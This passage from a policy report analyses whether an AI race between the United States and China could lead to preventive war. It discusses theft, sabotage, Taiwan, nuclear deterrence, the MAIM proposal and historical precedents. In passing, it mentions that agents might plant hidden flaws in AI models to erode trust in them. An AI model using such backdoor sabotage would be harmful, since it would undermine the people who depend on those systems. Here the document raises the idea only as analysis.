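China could copy faster by stealing a trained model, although it has too few chips to run one on the American scale. Theft is unlikely to start a war. When the United States discovered that Soviet spies had taken the design of its plutonium bomb, it prosecuted some of them and tightened security.

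Theft may even reduce the risk of war, because a state that expects to steal a copy of the leading AI models has less to fear from waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to make its own preparations to steal or reverse-engineer AGI in case China gets it first.

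### Sabotage and threats

Sabotage would slow the United States down without giving China any new technology. In a comparable case, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

A few months' delay might matter more in AI than it did in uranium enrichment. If the United States is about eight months ahead, a campaign that delayed American companies by eight months would let China catch up, unless the United States delayed China in return. Mueller points out that even a mutual exchange might suit the losing side, as a chess player will give up a rook for a queen. A threat to retaliate in kind is therefore a weak deterrent, and a threat to do something much worse is stronger only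 if China believes it.

China could also try to make the United States distrust its own AI models. IAPS suggests that Chinese agents might plant hidden flaws in the models, or merely claim to have done so. Military commanders would then hesitate to rely on the models, even though a military advantage would depend on using them.

The main attraction of sabotage is that a state can deny it. Mueller thinks an attacker that expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter, but that an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. China might be able to pass off a fire at one data centre as an accident, but not a campaign that held back every leading American company for a year. China would also have to consider how Americans would react to deaths. IAPS's list of possible Chinese actions includes assassinating leading AI researchers, which would probably anger the American public far more than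 damage to computers.

China could threaten something that the United States values more than AI, instead of damaging American AI directly. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, chipmaking equipment and weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Such threats can therefore win concessions on technology. Persuading Washington to give up AGI would be much harder, and economic threats lose force as the target finds other suppliers. IAPS notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might dismiss a serious one.

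### Taiwan and its chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. If the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, stopping all new chips for that year would leave American companies with about 30% of the computing power they had expected. A blockade of Taiwan would do less damage, since TSMC's factories in Arizona would keep working, but no act of sabotage seems likely to do nearly as much.

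China probably couldn't use the captured factories. They depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, imported materials and engineers who might flee, so production would probably stop soon after an invasion. China would gain only in relative terms, because its own less advanced chip factories would keep producing.

A blockade would also leave American companies with the chips they already own. If AGI were six months away, they could probably build it with those. Cutting off Taiwan therefore makes most sense for a government that expects AGI in several years, but such a government also has the least reason to hurry. This makes it less likely that an approaching American breakthrough would by itself lead China to invade Taiwan, unless Chinese leaders wanted the island anyway and thought their chance to take it was passing.

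In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that AGI could help whichever side had it first in a conventional war. For example, better targeting might let China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he guesses that AGI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground or water within view of the other side's sensors. If China's leaders expected the United States to have AGI first, they might well think their prospects in Taiwan would get worse each year.

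A war over Taiwan could also remove some of the restraints on attacking American AI. IAPS expects strikes on American soil to seem less outlandish once the two countries are fighting. Mueller notes that either side might hit the other's AI industry to weaken it, whatever started the war.

### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The centres were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon's cloud-computing arm then said it could not restart several of them, as Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a later attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026),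 but Iran's military has obvious reasons to exaggerate.

These attacks show that data centres are soft targets, and that cheap weapons can put one out of use for more than six months. But they are poor evidence about a preventive attack on AI. Iran was already at war when the drones struck, because the United States and Israel had begun bombing it the day before, so it did not risk starting a war by attacking. The drones also hit ordinary cloud-computing sites, not the places where American companies train their best models. And Iran lies just across the Gulf from both countries it hit, while China is roughly 10,000 kilometres from most American data centres.

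Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, doubt that China could destroy American AI by bombing it, partly because of the distance. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and that the chip supply is fragile. Both points are probably right. China might be able to cripple a few enormous sites, but American companies would still have many smaller ones.

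The most extreme option IAPS lists is detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States, which could destroy electronics across much of the country and delay AI development by years. This would be an attack on all of American society, and China would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

### Fearon on the limits of an AI advantage

Whether any of these actions could be worth the risk depends on what China would lose by waiting. Fearon argues that China would lose much less than people fear, because the United States would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation even if it had AGI.

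Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were new because a state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so by his reasoning even an enormous wealth gap created by AI would give the United States little power to coerce China.

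Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. In Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, a rising state can demand more because it has become more likely to win a war. In a nuclear crisis, the likelihood of winning a war affects the terms much less, so even a large AI lead might not shift bargaining power very far.

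The United States could escape this only by destroying China's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or by building a nearly perfect defence. A surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. If China had 200 missiles able to reach the United States and an American attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13%. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a success rate of about 99.95% on each.

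This arithmetic assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on China's command system might stop all of them at once, which is why AI worries people more than better bombs do. Fearon answers that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or the government before the system recovered. China could also isolate its nuclear controls further from outside networks and give its forces printed code tables for communication.

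Fearon also argues that nobody could test a plan for a disarming strike. An air traffic system is complicated too, but its operators run it every day and learn from its failures. A disarming strike would happen once, and its thousands of steps would never have been carried out together before. An AI could simulate the strike many times, but nobody would know whether the simulation was right. An American president who ordered the strike would therefore be risking several cities on an estimate that nobody could check.

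Here Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who asks in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. To track every hidden weapon, a computer would have to combine reports from huge numbers of sensors. Fearon says Geist goes further than he does, arguing that this may be too complex for any computer to do in time. The defender can make it harder still with decoys. If Geist is right, a more intelligent AI would not help much, because the obstacles are the amount of calculation required and missing information.

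Missile defence looks even less promising. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. And if new sensors made submarines easy to find at sea, China could move its missile submarines to Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

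Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. But he thinks sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible if we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. The only rational response would then be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, since nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI.

His case is weakest on timing. China can respond to each new threat, but digging tunnels and building submarines takes years, and an AI that moved fast enough might open a gap faster than China could close it. Fearon recognises that trying to restore a secure deterrent could also be dangerous. For example, missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch are harder to hack, but they cannot be recalled.

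### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, takes the opposite view. In restating its argument, Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular weapon than on the ability to invent and field new ones faster than everyone else. They argue that a country with many superhuman AI scientists would not need to choose a weapon beforehand, because it could keep trying until something worked, and might find a way round nuclear deterrence.

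They expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state would get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if research suddenly began to run at machine speed.

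In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the same belief to argue against racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and rival governments know it, then the reason for the United States to race is also a reason for China to stop the United States by force. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that a race would be more dangerous to international stability than the nuclear race was, and would also raise the risk of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

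Neither side can test its case. Fearon can show that every specific threat he considers has a plausible answer, but not that a superintelligence would fail to find one that has none. His opponents can always appeal to inventions that nobody has yet imagined, which are possible but give a government very little to plan with. Fearon is more convincing about what the United States would dare to do. An untested way of disarming China would have to work almost perfectly, and if it failed, millions of Americans might die. Chinese leaders would be less confident that the United States would hold back, because if they were wrong they would lose their cities and perhaps their rule.

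IAPS distinguishes between a decisive advantage, which a state may still suffer heavy losses in using, and an overwhelming one, which would let it win with almost no losses. If even a few dozen Chinese warheads survived, the United States might be able to defeat China and still not think victory worth the losses, especially if AI was making Americans rich. The fear that superintelligence would end China's status as a great power is therefore warranted only if it gives the United States something closer to an overwhelming advantage.

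*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the University of Pennsylvania paper that doubts AGI would bring easy victories, concludes that preventive war over AI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this doubt. They may not, and as Mueller argues, stability depends on what leaders believe. If Beijing accepted Fearon's reasoning, the risk of war would fall even if he were wrong.

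Fearon considers it unlikely that a leader would coldly plan a nuclear first strike on the basis of better AI. He worries more about a crisis already under way, in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. In this report's terms, that war would be preemptive, although an earlier power shift might have helped create the crisis.

### Nuclear weapons and the decision to attack

American nuclear weapons discourage a Chinese attack because the United States could retaliate. China's own weapons also discourage one by making it less risky to wait, since the United States can't safely press a nuclear-armed China too hard.

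As a rough illustration, suppose China's leaders value their present position at 100 and would lose all of it in a nuclear war. Without Chinese nuclear weapons to limit American demands, they might lose 40 from an American AI lead. If an attack were certain to prevent that lead, they would gain from it as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 40%. If China's arsenal reduced the loss from 40 to 10, they would accept no more than a 10% risk. If the attack also had only an even chance of working, they would accept about 5%. It is hard to think of a serious attack on the American mainland with such a low risk of nuclear war.

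The calculation reverses if Chinese leaders think the lead will destroy their deterrent. They might then lose nearly everything by waiting, and they might accept almost any risk to prevent that. An AI lead is therefore most dangerous when it threatens China's second-strike capability, and a more secure Chinese arsenal would make war less likely, even though Americans would not welcome such an arsenal. China seems to be building one. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

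Nuclear weapons could also make smaller attacks more tempting. If both governments are desperate to avoid nuclear war, each may think the other will tolerate many attacks that fall short of it. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir. This started a war that killed around a thousand people, though neither side used its nuclear weapons.

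Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack on a country's own territory. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries had been at war for more than three years, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a sudden attack in peacetime. But a Chinese official arguing that limited strikes were safe would cite it.

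This suggests that the most likely Chinese attack would be a covert one against the AI companies. It would cost little and might seem unlikely to lead to nuclear war. The greatest danger would come afterward, if the sabotage did more damage than China intended, or if the United States retaliated and neither government knew where to stop.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage can create stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, each great power watches its rivals' AI projects and is ready to disable any that might produce superintelligence, and none tries to build it because each knows its rivals are ready to do the same.

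A state would begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and eventually to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will behave roughly like this anyway, so they want to make the process more predictable. They propose that states agree on a ladder of escalation, talk regularly about what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

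IAPS separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that it should, and Delaney has estimated how likely it is to happen. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 25% is not the chance of war, since Delaney considers cyberattacks far more likely than missiles.

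MAIM resembles MAD mostly in name. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, and both sides are safe as long as neither strikes first. MAIM is instead a standing threat of preventive attack, since a state strikes before it has suffered any harm. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the threat would be credible, given the number of targets. They see no obvious point at which a state should carry it out, because AI improves in many small steps. IAPS adds that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that China never saw one change big enough to justify an attack.

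Knowing what a rival is doing is also a problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that two governments, watching each other with near paranoia and unsure when the critical moment had come, would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that reached superintelligence before an attack came might be able to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

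They also make the simpler objection that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to a threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well keep going and hope for the best. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro, the threat of attack worked only because an attack would have harmed the builder beyond the loss of the programme. Sabotage aimed narrowly at AI might not do that, and wider attacks that did would carry a greater risk of war.

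Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody adopted MAIM. They say that MAIM does have a threshold, the intelligence recursion, and that most projections allow months or years between the start of the recursion and superintelligence. They also don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Although nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, nobody has yet tested the limit.

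The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because a rival might not know whether the critical event in AI research had happened. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and the only uncertainty is how much damage would bring retaliation. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but a Chinese observer could not have identified a single day when the line was crossed.

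Hendrycks and Khoja partly retreat in response to the objection that giving up is as bad for a state as being attacked. They say MAIM would be useful even if a rival kept going, because protecting its data centres would take money and time, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that governments will not accept inspections without strong pressure, which the threat of sabotage could supply. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, but that is a much weaker claim than the original one that no state would dare to build superintelligence.

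*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders. In 2023 he called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development, with members willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. That plan also depends on detecting a violation in time. But its members would agree in advance on what counts as a violation, whereas MAIM in its simplest form leaves each government to decide for itself when to attack.

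The two camps also disagree about whether to protect data centres. Mazarr prefers what he calls resilience, which includes dispersing and defending AI facilities so that nobody expects to gain by attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes deterring AI-related conflict by making the American AI industry able to survive an attack. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence through MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

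Which of these is right depends on how China would react to losing its milder options. If it believed its nuclear weapons would keep it safe under an American lead, it would probably give up on sabotage, and stronger defences would reduce the risk of war. If it thought the lead would destroy it as a great power, closing off sabotage could push it towards something worse. Fearon's argument is therefore relevant even to people concerned only with protecting data centres.

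### Models and war games

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats sabotage as something that governments might regulate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a gloomier result with a game-theory model of the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The following payoffs are invented but have the same structure, with the American result given first:

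| | China shows restraint | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back too. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither did. RAND found that adding wonder weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the game made matters worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition normally helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. This may be because an AI breakthrough could end the contest before any punishment arrived.

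The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose that retaliation lowered the payoff for sabotaging a restrained rival from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 a government would get by leaving that rival alone. Mutual restraint would then be stable, but so would mutual sabotage, and each government's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. So far the real contest looks more like this version, since both countries spy on each other's AI companies but neither is known to have wrecked the other's training runs.

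RAND ran a series of war games in which participants had to advise the American government after the apparent arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures to carry it out. This supports Mueller's view that beliefs about AI can drive decisions independently of what AI can do. But this is evidence about American advisers, and Chinese officials might have reacted differently.

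*Intelligence Rising*, a longer-running game, covers the years before AGI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

The game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions, totalling almost 200 hours of play, and found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Good endings nearly always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because teams that could not protect their work risked losing it to others.

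These results come from the recollections of the facilitators, who designed or ran the game. They had to decide beforehand how much damage a cyberattack would do and how quickly AI would improve, so the sessions can't show whether those assumptions are realistic. The players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them more reckless than real leaders, or more willing to trust a rival they were facing in person and would have dinner with afterwards.

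## The leading democracy's incentive to lock in its lead

If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, the commitment problem would reverse. China could then expect its position to improve, because it might catch up by copying, stealing or developing the technology, while the United States could expect its own position to weaken. Chinese leaders might promise to keep accepting American terms after catching up, but nobody could enforce that promise, and American leaders would have little reason to believe it.

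### The example in reverse

Fearon's model covers this case if the two countries swap roles. As before, δ is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10. With its lead, the United States would win a war today with probability 0.9. In the next period, China's chance of winning will recover from 0.1 to 0.5 and stay there. War would reduce the United States' payoff by 0.5.

If the United States fights at once, it gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.5, or 8.5.

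If it waits, China can at most buy it off with the whole benefit of the first period. From the second period on, China demands 0.5 for its even odds and another 0.05 because the United States would rather not pay for a war. That leaves the United States with 0.45 per period, so waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 5.05.

The United States therefore fights, and it would do so at any cost below 8, compared with 4 for China in the original example. If a war would cost the United States 5 or more, it would later give up anything to avoid one, so China could take the entire benefit from the second period on. Waiting would then be worth only 1 to the United States, while fighting would be worth 9 minus the cost of the war, so fighting would be better as long as that cost was below 8.

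Taken literally, this means the leading side would accept losses from war equal to four fifths of everything in dispute. That is hard to believe, and it follows mainly from the assumption that the rising side takes everything the other will not fight for, which makes even a ruinous war compare well with peace. If the rising side instead later took only the share that matches its chance of winning, waiting would be worth 5.5 to the United States, and it would fight only if its losses from war were below 3.5.

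| | China, before an American lead | United States, once it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of winning later | 10% | 50% |
| Value of fighting now, at a cost of 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Value of waiting | 1.45 | 5.05 |
| Fights at any cost below | 4 | 8 |
| Same limit if the rising side takes only a share matching its odds | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Under the milder assumption, the two countries are almost equally tempted to fight. The model gives little support to the idea that a leading state is twice as willing to fight as a lagging one, but it shows that a lead is no reason to feel secure if it is about to end.

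The example also assumes that everyone knows China will recover, and that the recovery happens all at once. Like the original, it treats war as final, but bombing or hacking Chinese data centres would probably only delay China. In the model, delaying China's recovery by one period is worth about 0.5 to the United States, so an attack that achieved only this would be worthwhile only if the United States lost very little by it. The United States would then face the same choice again one period later.

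### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash similarly rank an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than an attack to prevent one, though they consider war unlikely in either case. They base this ranking on three scenarios rather than a numerical model. Their working paper ranked the two kinds of preventive war, while the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, ranks preventive attacks. The later ranking is easier to accept, because it is much easier to imagine the United States launching a cyberattack on a Chinese training run than going to war to stop it.

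The variables in their framework suggest why a monopoly might be the more dangerous situation. Before anyone has AGI, a government has to act on forecasts that may be wrong. A government that has AGI has seen what it can do, so it can be much surer of what it would lose if a rival got it too. AGI might also make the attack easier and more likely to work, for instance by finding flaws in Chinese networks that human hackers had missed. Clark takes the RAND analysis to mean that attacks are most likely to come from a leading state that believes the technology is immensely powerful.

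There are also good reasons for a state with a monopoly to leave its rival alone. It could spend the time preparing defences against the systems its rival would eventually have, and if AGI was making it rich, it would have more to lose in a war. The United States would also be returning to something like its present position when China caught up, and it can live with its present position. (A government that had grown used to a monopoly might not see it that way.)

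CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for restraint on much the same grounds. It says China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and it expects several centres of power in the coming decades whatever Washington does. Fearon makes the same deterrence argument about China's arsenal. If the paper is right, China could not extract much from the United States even after catching up, and the 0.45 per period in the example is too low.

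Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that nuclear weapons would keep the leading side calm. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But they think either country might accept a danger of nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Their precedent is the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba.

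The Cuban missile crisis fits the case of a leading state fairly well. In October 1962 the United States had many more nuclear weapons that could reach its rival than the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have narrowed the gap. Kennedy blockaded the island, and according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he later put the odds of war between one in three and even. But he decided against the air strike his military advisers wanted, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He was willing to run a very high risk of war to stop a rival from gaining ground, but he tried hard to do it without fighting.

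President Trump talks about AI as a contest in which losing the lead would be a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. A president who really saw AI this way would have a strong motive to stop China from catching up, though slogans are poor evidence of what a president would do in a crisis.

### American plans for a Chinese breakthrough

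In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It discusses what the United States might do to keep China from getting AGI. The report divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe.

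Stokes wants the American government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. Possible measures include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese systems, including strikes before China has AGI. Because the United States is now months ahead, this is partly a plan for a Chinese breakthrough that suddenly threatens the American lead.

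The plan also covers what the United States should do if it fails to build AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also advises preparing to steal Chinese AGI, similar to the theft that American companies now accuse Chinese companies of. But he admits that American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets for decades.

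CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance to whoever built it. A country would have to turn it into growth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of getting them, and it might sometimes fail. That weakens the case for bombing. If China needed years to turn AGI into military power, the United States could use those years to catch up, and theft would be a much safer way to do that than an air strike. Stokes proposes only that the government study the option, but his own account of AGI makes it hard to see when a strike would be worth the risk of a general war.

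William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future uses "the height of recklessness". Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, an objection that applies to either country. Stokes seems to recognise the difficulty, since he wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what they would need to know before acting.

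Chinese planners know that a think tank does not speak for the US government, but a public report from Washington that discusses bombing Chinese data centres still gives them one more reason to think that the United States would use force to stay ahead.

### American debates over the Soviet and Chinese bombs

From the beginning, some Americans wanted to keep the nuclear monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them if it tried.

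The Truman administration tried a treaty instead. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have controlled the world's atomic industry, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb program first. Moscow rejected the plan. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will use a lead in superintelligence somewhat similarly, to set up a nonproliferation regime that he thinks only American leadership could bring about.

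Calls for preventive war became more common after the first Soviet test in August 1949, when the United States still had far more bombs but could see that its advantage would shrink. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

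NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because American atomic bombs would probably not make it surrender and its troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. The idea came back after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower refused, and the national security policy he approved at the end of 1954 ruled out preventive war.

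It is hard to say whether morality or prudence mattered more. The United States had too few bombs in 1946 to be sure of winning, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had its own and could use them on American allies. American leaders may never have had a year in which they could expect to win a preventive war without heavy losses, so we can't infer much from their refusal about what they would have done with a better option. AI might give a future president that option, or at least lead one to believe it existed.

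China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s is a closer precedent. The United States was far stronger and had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China could not strike American territory. Kennedy still thought a nuclear China would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by commandos from Taiwan.

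Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He thought a Chinese bomb would change the balance in Asia much less than people feared, and that bombing would only delay the programme and might miss some sites. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

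The United States has already had to decide whether to use force to stop China from acquiring a decisive military technology. It chose to wait, though the conditions for using force were much easier than they would be today. That restraint may owe a good deal to Robert Johnson's judgement that a Chinese bomb would not matter much. An adviser who thought the same of Chinese AGI would probably be just as persuasive, but one who expected superintelligence to bring dominance could not use Johnson's argument.

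### Attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran

Democracies have been much more willing to attack weaker states. When Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no good way to retaliate. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

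The Israeli attack of September 2007 on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was more successful. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies were sure that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years. Its silence let the Syrian government avoid a humiliating choice about whether to retaliate. Syria did not rebuild the reactor. A secret attack on a Chinese AI project might also give Beijing room to do nothing, if neither side wanted to publicise it.

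The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the largest preventive war that a democracy has fought in recent decades. It had broad political support, and the Senate authorised it by 77 votes to 23. The leaders who ordered it expected to win quickly and defeated the Iraqi army within weeks, but they underestimated the losses that would follow. Around 4,500 American soldiers died in the war and the occupation.

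Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that they had set Iran back only a few months, and the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. About eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran again, although its nuclear programme was not their only reason. These attacks resemble the version of the model in which an attack only delays the rival and the attacker soon has to decide whether to attack again.

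*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses data on cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A state was more likely to do either when it had a history of violent conflict with the other, when their foreign policies diverged widely and when the state building the weapons was highly autocratic. China fits this description from an American point of view, except that the two countries' only large war, in Korea, ended in 1953.

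The data include attacks that governments considered and then rejected, so these findings are a better guide to which programmes alarm other states than to which ones they will bomb. Autocracies also attack nuclear facilities. Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in September 1980, about eight months before the Israelis did, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr during the 1980s. The cases of Israel and Iraq count against the claim that democracies avoid preventive war, but they don't show that democracies are especially prone to it.

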